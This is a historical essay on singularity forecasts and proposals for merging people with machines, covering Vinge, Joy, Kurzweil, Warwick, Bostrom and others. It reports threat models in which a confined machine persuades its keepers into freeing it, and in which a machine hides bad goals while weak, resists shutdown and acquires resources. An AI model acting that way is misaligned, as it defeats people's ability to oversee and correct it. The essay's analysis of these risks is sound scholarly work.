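### Vinge's deadline and the case against stopping

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted from the hardware trend that human dominance would end. Vinge, a novelist who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, presented the paper at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that "shortly after, the human era will be ended". The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been saying "thirty years" for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates. He said he would be surprised if superhuman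 intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023, but the 2030 date has not yet passed.

He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people
- large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users
- links between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent
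- biological improvements to the human intellect

All of these except the first include people in the result. Vinge's Singularity therefore fits both the replacement view and the merger view, although he expected it to end the human era either way.

His date depended on how much computing a brain does, and experts' estimates of that differed far more than Moravec's and Sandberg's did. At a workshop in 1992, most participants thought machines would match the brain's raw power in 10 to 40 years. A minority suspected that single neurons did much more computing than people believed. If so, the machines of the time could be ten orders of magnitude behind the brain. Closing that gap would take 33 doublings, or 50 years at 18 months each. Vinge thought progress in hardware might stall before then, because the design work would become too complex to automate.

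But he thought nobody could prevent the Singularity if it was possible. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that bans such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He believed progress would continue even if every government understood and feared the threat.

This argument has a gap, because Vinge also thought that nobody would control a superhuman machine. Countries race for a weapon because the winner can use it, but there is no advantage in being first to build a machine that nobody controls. A government that believed him would have a reason to stop even if its rivals carried on, and a stronger reason to persuade them to stop too. The best reply is that nobody knows beforehand which advance will be the fatal one. Each earlier advance makes money, so a government that stops early gives up those benefits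 to avoid a danger that might still be several steps away.

Vinge also rejected a proposal by Eric Drexler, the best-known advocate of nanotechnology, to build the machine and keep it confined. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. The prisoner could do more than 2,700 years of thinking while the masters did one day's worth, and could eventually offer "helpful advice" that would also set the prisoner free. Drexler's other safeguard was to build rules into the machine's mind. Vinge expected that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less capable, and that competition would favour machines without them.

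A prisoner who knows little about the masters might spend 2,700 years on a plan that fails at once, because extra time to think does not supply missing information. The masters could also refuse to act on any advice they did not understand, but then they would get little use out of the machine. This tradeoff is probably the more durable part of Vinge's point, since a confined machine becomes less confined as people rely more on its answers.

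Vinge called a human-level mind that runs faster "weak superhumanity". He doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight. "Strong superhumanity" would need a better kind of mind, and he thought the best guesses about the future should start from this strong form. Faster chips alone supply only the weak form, which limits what one can infer from Moravec's curve.

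### Amplifying people instead

Vinge was interested in an alternative to AI called intelligence amplification (IA), which uses computers to raise human intelligence instead of building a separate one. He thought IA was "very likely" an easier way to reach superhuman ability than AI, because engineers would only need to extend minds that already exist. He wrote that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any existing written intelligence test.

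Licklider had wanted much the same partnership in 1960, but Vinge listed more things to build. He suggested that programs searching for the best solution among many could show their progress to a person, who would steer them by intuition. Artists could work with image-generating programs as partners, and decision-support systems could take guidance from their users as well as give it. He also wanted software that helped groups think better than their members, and network access for people away from their desks. He thought the Internet was advancing fastest and might bring on the Singularity before anything else did. Smartphones have since given most people network access away from a desk without making them superhuman by any ordinary standard.

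His most testable proposal was to let human-computer teams enter chess tournaments. Programs could already beat almost everyone, but few people had asked what a good player could do with one. Chess players began testing this in 1998, and the results changed as the programs improved.

Vinge also considered wiring computers to the nervous system. He thought even 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke patients who could otherwise communicate only by choosing from menus. A connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits a second, but it would need a huge number of precisely placed electrodes. Adding a new channel of that capacity to a brain's existing ones would be far harder. He suggested adding the connections while the brain was still forming, and proposed trying this on animal embryos.

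Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be safer than building intelligent machines, but by the end of the paper he no longer thought so. One of his reviewers had pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Butler had noticed in 1865 that extra limbs go to people who can pay for them, but Vinge worried more that the elite would still have the evolved human tendency to treat competition as deadly. He thought a machine built from scratch might be kinder than an amplified human.

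Vinge's other worry applies even if everyone's intelligence is amplified. He thought a mind that lived for thousands of years without growing would end up repeating itself, while one that grew might come to feel little kinship with the person it started as. He expected such minds to exchange thoughts at very high speed, and perhaps to copy and merge parts of themselves, until it was no longer clear where one self stopped. At best, he thought, people would become their own successors, but very little of them would still be recognisable, so for Vinge a successful merger could resemble replacement.

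By 2005 he had a partial remedy for the problem of the elite, which was to make research on amplification public and share its benefits as widely as possible. One of his reasons was that large numbers of thoughtful people might help keep events under control. This would not help if someone achieved a much larger amplification in secret, and he accepted that no ban could prevent that.

### Successors as children, or as a mistake

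Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, did not share these worries. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994), he answered the title's question: "Yes, but they will be our children." He took the idea of "mind-children" from Moravec and saw no point in dividing the future into "us" and "them".

His case rests on how little a human brain can take in. The psychologist Thomas Landauer had reviewed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to music and later took memory tests. No one retained more than about 2 bits a second for long. At that rate, someone who studied 12 hours a day for 100 years would learn about 3 billion bits, less than a compact disc holds. Memorising Shakespeare's complete works, which contain 130 million bits, would take at least four years. Events in computer chips were already millions of times faster than those in brain cells. To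 a mind that ran a million times faster than a person's, half a minute would feel like a year.

Landauer's figure is also a problem for milder forms of merger. A cable into the optic nerve could deliver a million bits a second, but if the brain keeps only two of them, the user would see more without learning any faster. Minsky's own plan avoids this by replacing the brain. He imagined first attaching accessories to it, perhaps through millions of tiny electrodes in the bundle of nerves between its two halves, and eventually replacing every part. Each replacement would need to copy only the functions that matter to the other parts. People would eventually have turned themselves into machines, which he considered an improvement.

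Minsky relied on nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, to manufacture the parts. A million machines that each made a thousand parts a second could produce a trillion in about 17 minutes. Nobody has built such machines. When he informally polled audiences, at least three quarters of the listeners thought human lives were already long enough. The response appalled him, and it suggests that many people would have turned down the future he was offering.

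Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, started from almost the same forecast but wanted development to stop. Bill Joy was chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems and had helped design several microprocessors. Until 1999 he thought that chips would stop improving at their usual rate in about 2010. Then a physicist told him that circuits made from single molecules had become practical, and he concluded that the trend could continue for another 30 years. He expected machines in 2030 to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which is 20 doublings at 18 months each. Molecular circuits did not replace silicon as he expected, but chipmakers found other ways to keep improving chips.

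Joy thought a millionfold increase in computing power would be enough to carry out the plans of Moravec and of Ray Kurzweil, whose prediction of a merger with robots had first alarmed him in 1998. He doubted that a person copied into a machine would still be that person, or even human. The robots, he wrote, "would in no sense be our children". Minsky and Joy therefore disagreed more about whether anybody would survive the change than about what engineers could build.

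Joy also took seriously a passage arguing that people would let machines make more and more decisions, because machines made them better, until switching them off "would amount to suicide". He had read it in Kurzweil's book before learning that Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wrote it. Butler's 1863 letter makes much the same argument, so the argument's merits do not depend on Kaczynski. Joy also quoted at length an economic version by Moravec. Moravec argued that in a completely free market, robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live, though taxes on the robots might support people for a long time. In Restrepo's model, people's wages stay tied to the computing their work saves, but that would not help them much if land and energy prices rose faster than wages.

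Joy feared self-replication most. A bomb explodes once, but a robot, an engineered germ or a microscopic machine might copy itself, and a small group could create one with knowledge alone. He argued that shields against these things would be at least as dangerous as the things themselves, so the only realistic option was "relinquishment", or giving up some kinds of research. His friend Danny Hillis, a computer designer, told him that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them, but this did not reassure him.

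Joy had a precedent against Vinge's claim that nobody can hold back. The United States had given up biological weapons unilaterally, and an international convention banned them in 1972. This shows that a powerful country can stop, but the Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly ran a very large biological weapons programme for years, which shows how badly such an agreement needs inspections. Joy did say that giving up the new technologies would require inspections on an unprecedented scale, because companies were developing them for ordinary markets.

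In their reply to Joy, John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid doubted the forecast itself. They recalled that in the 1950s, when engineers had made little progress on large nuclear power plants, futurists predicted a small one in every home, while pessimists expected a nuclear apocalypse.

### Hardware without software

The main objection to all these forecasts is that a computer as powerful as a brain won't be intelligent until someone works out what software it should run. Dan Clemmensen, commenting on Moravec's article, guessed that reprogrammable chips could already give an affordable computer the power of Deep Blue for any task. If so, he wrote, human-level AI was "'merely' a small matter of programming".

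Moravec had been arguing about this since the early 1970s. His adviser at Stanford, John McCarthy, believed that existing computers were fast enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec thought the computers were hopelessly slow. He pointed out that the power of computers in general grew a hundred thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers kept buying cheaper machines, so a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS, which he equated with the computing power of an insect. He thought this was why AI had failed for those 30 years. From 1990 the computing power available to AI programs doubled every year, and programs soon began to read print, recognise speech and drive vehicles across the country.

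Hanson objected that Moravec's examples came from fields such as vision and chess, which many AI researchers had avoided because they obviously needed fast computers. Those researchers had chosen problems that seemed to depend on a program's knowledge, which faster chips would not supply. He also asked whether Moravec would fire most AI researchers and spend their salaries on supercomputers for those who remained.

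Moravec answered the question about salaries with a small model. A thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would have enough computing power for human-level AI in year 20. If their employer fired half of them and doubled the computing power of the others, it would be ready in year 19, and ten researchers with supercomputers would have it in year 14. But he did not believe ten people could get through enough trial and error by then, because luck depends on "having enough lottery tickets". He was conceding that discoveries take time and people as well as computers, so chip prices can't be used to predict when they will happen.

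Vinge took the objection more seriously as time went on. In 1993 he had already expected the software to be tricky and to arrive only after the hardware had passed the brain. In September 1998, in an email discussion with Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he ranked the possible futures by likelihood. In second place he put "no Singularity", because people would never learn to manage complicated software. In 2005 he suggested, not altogether seriously, that the best possible software might improve only with the logarithm of the hardware:

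S = k·log₁₀H

Here H is the power of the hardware, S is the effectiveness of the software and k is a constant. Each tenfold gain in hardware power adds k to the software's effectiveness, so a millionfold gain adds only 6k. Hardware that doubles in power every 18 months becomes ten times as powerful every five years, so under this formula the software improves at a constant rate while the hardware grows exponentially. This contradicts the first premise of the replacement view, that machine ability grows much faster than human ability. Vinge still thought the Singularity was the most likely future without a catastrophe, but he no longer considered it certain.

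Later events support part of the objection. In 2004 the Virginia Tech machine reached Moravec's 1988 estimate of the brain's computing power, but nothing resembling a human mind followed for many years. Speed alone was clearly not enough, though Moravec could reply that AI researchers had no access to such machines.

McCarthy's side of the argument has done worse. The language models of the 2020s need vastly more computing power than any machine of the 1970s had, and nobody has found a way to do the same work on a computer of that size. Their developers also avoided the problem of managing complicated software by training models on examples instead of writing out their abilities line by line. Moravec had expected this in 1998, when he wrote that learning programs adjust large numbers of settings better than "overburdened programmers" can. He predicted that large computers at the factory would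 do the training and that manufacturers would copy the results into many smaller machines.

For language models, however, the examples were mostly text that people had written. Hanson was right that such programs would need a great deal of knowledge, and nobody could have predicted from computing prices when enough of it would be online.

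## 2000–2005: roboticists and futurists predict a merger

Vinge and Joy had treated growing computing power as a danger to people. Between 2000 and 2005, several well-known scientists and inventors replied that people could keep up by putting machines into their bodies. Butler had played with a similar idea in 1865, but these writers recommended it as an answer to the fear of being replaced. One of them tested it by having surgeons connect a nerve in his arm to a computer.

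### Robot parts for people

Rodney Brooks ran the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and built humanoid robots, so reporters kept asking him whether robots would take over. In *People are Morphing into Machines*, Brooks (2000) answered that they never would, because by then everyone would be part machine, and "we (the robot-people) will be a step ahead of them (the pure robots)".

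Brooks thought the change had already begun. Thousands of deaf people could hear through cochlear implants, which send electrical signals directly to the nerves, and trials of retina chips for blind people had started. One of his researchers, who had lost both legs, had recently stepped out of a lift on prototype robot legs with the wiring hanging out. Healthy people were having laser eye surgery at the shopping mall, and Brooks worried that he was missing out by still wearing glasses.

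The argument needs three premises.

1. The human body is a machine, so engineers can add parts to it or replace them.
2. Implants that treat illness will lead to implants that improve healthy people.
3. People will get the new parts as soon as robots do.

In Salon's *Flesh, robots and God*, an interview about his 2002 book *Flesh and Machines*, Brooks said that people are nothing more than interacting biomolecules. He also saw no reason in principle why a machine of silicon and steel could not have emotions. But he thought a person's consciousness might depend so closely on their own brain that nobody would manage to copy it into a machine for three or four hundred years.

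His medical examples don't establish the second premise, because a cochlear implant gives a deaf person some of the hearing that most people already have. When people told him that brain implants were abhorrent, he answered "botox", as The Irish Times' *Quality of human life to improve when meek robots inherit the earth* reports from a talk in Dublin. He was right that disgust can fade quickly, although a facial injection is much less risky than brain surgery. His argument from competition is better. He imagined schools banning pupils from switching on their internet implants during the SAT, the American college entrance test, and soon afterwards a new test that nobody could hope to pass without one. Each pupil would then have a reason to get an implant, even if all of them would have preferred a world without implants.

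The third premise is the weakest. A roboticist can install an untested chip in a robot immediately and discard the robot if it fails, but a chip for a person requires surgery, safety trials and materials that work with living tissue. Suppose chips double in power every 18 months and approving one for use in people takes six years. Chips would double in power four times during approval, so the newest implant would have a sixteenth of the power of the newest robot's chip for as long as the trend lasted. The person also contributes a brain, but its power does not double as the chips' does. Later critics of merging went further and argued that the human part would slow the pair down.

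Brooks also gave a reason not to worry that did not depend on implants. He told Salon that engineers would build robots gradually over 20 to 40 years, deciding which traits they liked and adding controls if the robots became "uppity". He thought a lone genius was about as likely to build a dangerous robot as to build a 747 in his backyard. In Dublin he doubted that engineers could match even a raccoon's intelligence and dexterity. If he was right about that, nobody needs an implant to stay ahead of robots. Otherwise, gradual progress offers less protection than he supposed, because the machines in Butler's prediction also took over through small improvements that somebody had wanted.

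He was more confident in the book. In a passage reproduced in Stanford's *Fast, Cheap, and Out of Control*, he wrote that "we will be taking over from ourselves." He added genetic engineering to the implants and predicted that people would redesign their bodies as freely as they already redesigned machines.

### Hawking's two remedies

The physicist Stephen Hawking was more worried than Brooks but recommended something similar. He told Highfield (2001), in *Roger Highfield talks to Stephen Hawking about life, the universe and everything*, that there was "a real danger that computers will develop intelligence and take over". He thought genetic engineering could improve people, but each change would take about 18 years to show its effect, while computers doubled their speed and memory every 18 months. He therefore wanted scientists to urgently develop direct connections between brains and computers,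 so that computers would add to human intelligence "rather than be in opposition".

If computing power doubles every 18 months, computers would become 2¹² = 4,096 times as powerful in the 18 years it takes one genetically altered child to grow up. If genetic engineering made each generation 10% more intelligent, three generations would gain 33% in 54 years, while computers would double in power 36 times and become about 69 billion times as powerful. The extra power would not necessarily make computers much more intelligent. Under Vinge's logarithmic formula for software, a 4,096-fold gain in hardware adds only 3.6 units of effectiveness. But nobody has shown that genetic engineering could deliver even a small fixed gain in every generation.

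The arithmetic therefore weakens the case for Hawking's first remedy and strengthens the case for his second, since someone with a brain link could connect it to a newer computer. It does not show that the person would stay in charge. They could use the computer's results, but a computer with its own aims might still pursue those aims while directly connected to the person's brain.

Many newspaper readers heard only about Hawking's remarks on genetic engineering. He had made the same remarks to the German magazine Focus as he had to Highfield, and in *Hawking*, published in The Independent, Carrell (2001) reported them as a call to engineer people genetically so that computers would not overtake them, with brain links as an alternative. In *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over*, Angelica (2001) complained that some of the meaning had been lost in translation into German and back into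 English. She worked for Kurzweil's website, which had asked Hawking for his original words. Those words match what he told Highfield in October, and they don't include "We should follow this road", a sentence about genetic modification that The Independent attributed to him.

Kurzweil (2001) had already replied to the newspaper version in *Response to Stephen Hawking*. He called genetic engineering through childbirth "absurdly slow" because machines would have passed the human level before the first altered children grew up. He thought altering adults' genes would not help much either, since their brains would still be made of slow biological cells. He agreed with Hawking about connecting brains to computers but expected this to let people keep up with AI only until about the middle of the century.

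After that, he wrote, citing Moravec, the joined mind would be 99.999…% nonbiological and the biological part would become "pretty trivial". If the two parts start equal and the machine part doubles every year, the machine share passes 99.999% in 17 years. Kurzweil did not mind, because he thought the machine intelligence would derive from human intelligence and could reflect human values, "if only we could achieve a consensus on what those are". Hawking wanted the link to prevent a takeover by machine intelligence, whereas Kurzweil wanted it so that people could become mostly machine.

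In 2014 Hawking repeated his 2001 warning but did not recommend brain links as a remedy. According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he said that full AI would redesign itself at an ever increasing rate, and that people, "limited by slow biological evolution, couldn't compete, and would be superseded". He had drawn the same contrast between slow biology and fast machines in 2001. He was answering a question about the new system he used to communicate, a modest human-machine partnership that learned how he thought and suggested the words he might want next. A short news interview can't show that he had given up on brain links. But his views don't fit the claim that opinion moved from fear towards integration, because he recommended integration in 2001 and was still afraid of AI in 2014.

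### Warwick's arm

Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, predicted in his book *March of the Machines* that machines would end human rule. *Come in humans, your time is up* (Warwick, 1997) summarises the book. Warwick argued that people dominate other animals only because they are more intelligent, and that machines would soon be more intelligent than people. He thought people could kill a person born with a thousand times normal brainpower, but could not get rid of a network as easily. A country that switched off its intelligent weapons would be exposed to its enemies, and the Internet was already too large and useful to turn off. He told readers to prepare for "a life of slavery, with human farms and maybe even human pets".

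The idea that people would become machines' pets was not new, since Butler had expected them to become the machines' horses and dogs. Warwick's explanation of why people would not switch the machines off was more useful. Turing had suggested cutting the power at strategic moments, but that works only if people can manage without the machines afterwards.

The following year Warwick began putting machines into his own body. His *Cyborg 1.0* recounts how, in August 1998, a surgeon implanted a chip in his arm that identified him by radio to his department's computer. For nine days, doors opened and lights came on as he approached, and a voice at the entrance said "Hello". An identity card could have done the same, but he found that the chip changed how he felt. In *The latest in silicon implants*, he told Times Higher Education that he and the computer had been like Siamese twins, and that losing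 the chip was like losing a friend.

By 2001 he was lecturing on implants as a possible way for people to stay in control. A notice from BCS Edinburgh (2001), a branch of the British Computer Society, attributes to "many scientists" the idea that people physically linked to machines could use machine intelligence directly and stay in charge however clever the machines became. The notice ends with the question of whether implants would really provide the answer.

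On 14 March 2002, surgeons put an array of 100 electrodes into the median nerve of Warwick's left arm, just below the wrist. *The Bionic Connection* (Selim and Drinkell, 2002) describes the array as about a sixteenth the size of a dime. Its 22 wires ran under the skin. A computer could read the nerve activity that moved his hand and could also stimulate the nerve. Warwick (2007) explained that he had chosen his arm because it seemed a little safer than his brain.

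Warwick, Gasson and colleagues (2003), in *The application of implant technology for cybernetic systems*, report three main tests:

- Blindfolded, he felt signals from force and slip sensors on a robotic hand and used them to grip an object he could not see with suitable force.
- He controlled the robotic hand in Reading over the Internet from New York, about 3,400 miles away.
- He steered an electric wheelchair by opening and closing his own hand, while the computer decoded the signals from his nerve.

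The implant stayed in for just over three months, until the connection through his skin wore out. It caused no infection, and the team found no lasting loss of feeling or movement. His responses to the stimulation improved considerably during the trial, which suggests he learned to interpret the signals.

This was evidence for a two-way link between a nerve and a machine, although it came from one healthy volunteer who was also running the project. "My body was effectively extended over the Internet," he told Scientific American's *Self-Experimenters*, a fair description of his link to the distant hand. But the signals concerned movement and touch. The implant did not help him remember, reason or learn any faster, and to steer the wheelchair he had to make hand movements that could have worked an ordinary switch.

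Other specialists were dismissive. New Scientist's *Nerve implant experiment "a gimmick"* (2002) quotes one who thought the experiment was good for the entertainment industry and would contribute nothing to neuroscience. That was probably too harsh about the sense of touch, which anyone with an artificial hand would like to have. But it was fair about the larger claim, because nothing Warwick did in 2002 tested whether an implant could help someone keep up with an intelligent machine. On the Futures Podcast's *Cyborg Experiments w/ Prof. Kevin Warwick*, he called the device a BrainGate implant, the name researchers later used when testing similar electrodes in the brains of paralysed people.

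Warwick's recommendation changed more clearly than his forecast. Scientific American still described him as dreaming of outwitting superintelligent machines, so he seems to have still feared them but come to see merging with machines as a way to avoid the danger.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil worked out a timetable for the merger. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that technological progress speeds up because each generation of tools helps to build the next, as when engineers use computers to design faster computers. Companies also spend more on improving a technology as it becomes cheaper and more useful, which speeds up progress further.

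He put this into a small model. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and let W be what engineers know about building computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. Together these give

dV/dt = aV

so computing power grows exponentially at a constant rate, a. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, at a rate g, this becomes

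dV/dt = a·e^(gt)·V

The growth rate is now growing too, and each doubling takes less time than the last. Kurzweil called this double exponential growth. The general formula he printed for it actually has t² in the exponent, which would make the growth rate rise only in a straight line. But the curve he fitted to twentieth-century computing data does have the shape he described:

C = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

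Here C is the number of calculations a second that $1,000 buys, after allowing for inflation. The formula gives these values:

| Year | Calculations a second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 14 months |
| 2025 | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 11 months |
| 2050 | 4 × 10²⁶ | 8 months |

Kurzweil estimated that a brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. He projected that $1,000 would buy that much computing power in about 2023, and as much as all human brains combined in about 2049.

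The obvious objection is that exponential growth in the real world tends to stop. Kurzweil used the example of rabbits in Australia, which multiply until they run out of food and space. Such growth follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens, so someone who fits a curve to the early part can't detect the ceiling. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and at first doubles every year, but cannot exceed a million. After ten years it is only 0.1% below a true exponential, and after fifteen years only 3% below. After twenty years it is half the exponential value and too close to the limit to double again.

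Kurzweil accepted this for any single method of computing. He expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019. But he argued that when one method reaches its limits, engineers move to another, so a series of S-curves forms a continuing exponential. Computing had already moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected three-dimensional circuits, perhaps built from carbon nanotubes, to come next. He thought the physical limits on computing would not matter for at least a century.

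The four successful changes of method are good evidence that the trend can continue when one method ends, but much weaker evidence that the next method will always be ready in time, because nothing in the model guarantees that engineers will discover it by then. The history therefore can't prove that the Singularity is inevitable, although USC's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes Kurzweil as treating his law as proof that it is.

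Computing power has kept growing, but more slowly than Kurzweil's curve. Measured in ordinary operations, Nvidia's January 2025 home graphics card only matches the curve's value for late 2016, which puts it about eight years behind. Kurzweil assumed, however, that the simpler calculations needed to imitate a brain would cost a hundredth as much. If that allowance is applied in full, the card is about two years behind.

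Kurzweil also claimed that the law covers technology in general. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he plotted major events from the origin of life to the World Wide Web and showed that the gaps between them had shrunk steadily. To answer the charge of picking convenient events, he combined fifteen lists by different compilers and found the same pattern. But all the compilers lived at about the same time. People tend to remember recent inventions in more detail than ancient ones, so their lists would cluster near the present even if progress had been steady. The computing data do not have this problem, because anyone can look up the speed and price of a machine.

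Kurzweil knew that hardware alone would not be enough. He expected most of the missing software to come from copying the brain's design, with effective models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. He also predicted that computers would learn to read and then work through all the world's literature, which is closer to how developers trained language models.

### Billions of robots in the bloodstream

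To connect people to this computing power, Kurzweil proposed nanobots, robots about the size of a blood cell or smaller. Billions of them would travel through the brain's capillaries and exchange wireless signals with nearby neurons, each other and outside computers. They would require no surgery and would reach the whole brain, whereas Warwick's array reached one nerve. A brain has about a hundred trillion connections between neurons, and Kurzweil thought nanobots would add many trillions more. People could also exceed Landauer's limit on human memory by storing memories in the machine part.

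As evidence, Kurzweil cited an experiment in San Diego in which researchers connected artificial neurons to living ones from spiny lobsters, and the mixed network behaved like a natural one. The experiment supports his claim that electronic and biological cells can work together, but it does not show how to build a robot that small, power it, or keep billions of them from blocking blood vessels. Kurzweil expected the technology by about 2030 because he thought machines were shrinking at a predictable rate, but nobody has yet built such a nanobot.

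Kurzweil gave two main dates. *Ray Kurzweil's predictions* quotes him as naming 2029 for a computer that passes a valid Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. He predicted the Singularity for 2045, when he said we would "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with machines.

Kurzweil's second date, 2045, is harder to justify than his first, 2029. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* points out that he chose it as the year when new hardware would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence, and that nothing in particular has to happen when hardware reaches that level. The changes he predicted for the early 2030s should already be drastic. The dates are also only 16 years apart, and yearly doubling over that time gives a factor of about 65,000. A billionfold increase takes 30 doublings, or one about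 every six and a half months, unless people also build vastly more computers.

Kurzweil expected people to survive the merger because he counted the result as human. "Future machines will be human, even if they are not biological," he wrote, since they would come from a civilisation that already combined people and machines. Joy had denied that such robots would be our children in any sense. No measurement could settle the disagreement, because "human" can mean everything that descends from us or only beings that resemble us. The merger avoids human obsolescence only if the word has the first meaning.

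Kurzweil was less sure whether an individual would survive. In the 2001 essay, he imagined that somebody scans his brain while he sleeps, builds a copy, and then tells him that his old brain is no longer needed. He would not agree that the copy was him, because he would still be there. Then he imagined replacing his brain a few neurons at a time. At each step he and his friends would say that he was the same person, yet the process ends as the first one does, with a new Ray and no old one. But our bodies also replace their matter gradually in ordinary life, and nobody thinks that kills us. He left the puzzle unsolved, though his plan for the merger depends on people being willing to go through something like the gradual replacement.

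Kurzweil expected that some people would refuse to merge with machines, and he thought the machines would serve them devotedly, using a trivial part of their intelligence. In his 2005 book, he invents a conversation between himself, a character from 2048 and a woman called Molly, who asks what will happen if she stays as she is. The character from 2048 promises her reverence, and she says that she will be his "revered pet". Kurzweil tells her that keeping biological life would take almost no resources, because the whole biosphere uses less than a millionth of the matter and energy in the solar system. He says that people try to preserve the rain forest for similar reasons, and Molly replies that this is just what she was afraid of.

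## 2014–2026: merging with AI as a plan for surviving superintelligence

Kurzweil expected superintelligent machines to look after anyone who declined to merge with them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that people should not count on this. Elon Musk and Sam Altman both publicly praised the book, and by 2017 both were recommending that people merge with AI to survive it. Bostrom had considered brain implants in the same book and thought they were unlikely to help.

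### How a machine with other goals could displace people

Bostrom argued that a machine could endanger people without being hostile to them. He held that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a machine could be very good at planning and have the sole goal of making as many paper clips as possible. He also held that a machine with almost any goal will tend to keep itself running, keep its goal unchanged, make itself more capable and acquire resources, because these would help it achieve that goal. The paper clip machine, for example, would have reason to keep itself running because it could make no more paper clips once switched off. People would be in its way because they could switch it off and because they use metal and energy that it could use.

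This matters only if the machine is also powerful enough to achieve its goals. Bostrom thought one project might pull so far ahead during an intelligence explosion that nobody could stop it. Its developers might get no warning, because a machine with bad goals would do best to behave well while it was still weak. He compared people's position with that of gorillas, whose survival now depends more on what people do than on what gorillas do.

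*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes a more exact version from the economist Joshua Gans. In his version, people lose control of an AI when three things are all true: its interests differ from theirs, it wants more resources than they and any weaker parties hold, and it has more power than they do. If any of these is false, the problem doesn't arise. For example, a machine that wanted only one data centre might leave people alone even if it didn't care about them.

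The easiest part of Bostrom's argument to doubt is that a very capable machine would pursue a single goal without limit. Nobody had built such a machine by 2014, and people pursue many goals and often stop when they have enough. His best reply is that even among many superintelligent machines, a single one like this would be dangerous if the others didn't restrain it.

Merging with AI might prevent it from displacing people, either by making them as capable as the machine, so that it would have no power over them, or by making person and machine one agent with no separate interests. Most of the dispute since 2014 has been about whether a brain implant could do either.

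### Why Bostrom doubted implants

Implanting electrodes in the brain can cause infection or bleeding, and the electrodes can shift. Bostrom cited a study in which Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than other patients on verbal fluency, selective attention and verbal memory. The study is weak evidence about implants meant to improve thinking, because the Parkinson's implants stimulate the brain to control symptoms and don't carry information to it. Somebody with a severe disability might accept the risks of an implant, but a healthy person would want a large benefit in return.

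Engineers may also find ways to avoid surgery. MIT Media Lab's *Merging Brain and AI at the Nanoscale* describes Deblina Sarkar's work on tiny electronic devices that would reach the brain without an operation. Subsense, the company Kurzweil joined in 2026, wants its users to inhale nanoparticles through the nose, according to Oreskovic. Both methods are still in development.

Surgical implants are also hard to upgrade. Anders Sandberg, who had disputed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, said in IEEE Spectrum's *The Ethics of Using Brain Implants to Upgrade Yourself* that he could get a new phone from a shop, but for a neural upgrade he would have to go to hospital and have something removed from his brain. Noland Arbaugh accepted this disadvantage when he became Neuralink's first patient and received what Vance points out was, by definition, the worst implant the company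 would ever make.

Bostrom's other doubts would remain even if implants were perfectly safe. The retina already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits a second, and a large part of the brain specialises in making sense of them. Someone who reads 240 words a minute takes in four words a second, which is 40 bits if a word of ordinary English carries about 10. The retina can send about 250,000 times as much, although its bits describe patterns of light rather than text. The slow step is turning those patterns into text, and a faster connection to the brain would not speed it up.

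To learn much faster, then, a person would need to understand incoming information faster, and Bostrom thought that understanding it involved almost the whole brain. An artificial replacement for a whole brain would be a human-level AI, and anyone who could build one could run it on a computer instead of implanting it in a person. On this argument, implants powerful enough to protect people from AI would arrive only after the AI itself.

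The best reply is that engineers might learn to imitate some parts of the brain long before others. Until they can imitate the rest, a person with an artificial memory might outperform both ordinary people and machines. But a desktop computer can also supply the memory, so the implant has to be much better than looking things up.

Bostrom also doubted that anyone could load knowledge straight into a brain. *SRG 4*, an online guide for people reading his book together, summarises his argument that each brain represents concepts in its own way. An implant that taught French would first have to learn how its owner's brain stores words, or the brain would have to learn the implant's code. Brains can do some of this learning. Warwick's responses to his implant's signals improved over three months, but they were simple signals about touch.

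Bostrom did favour improving people by biological means, so that more competent people would oversee the transition to superintelligence. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, he wrote that this would not let people "keep up with the machines", because computer hardware has far higher limits than brain tissue. It would also bring superintelligence sooner, since cleverer people would make faster progress in computer science, but he thought the better oversight would still make it worthwhile.

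### The case for merging

At a conference in California in June 2016, Musk said that even a benign superintelligence would leave people so far behind that they would be like house cats, and he suggested adding a digital layer to the brain so that they could keep up. He founded Neuralink the same year. In Dubai in February 2017, he blamed the problem on slow communication. He said a computer can send a trillion bits a second, whereas a person typing on a phone manages about 10.

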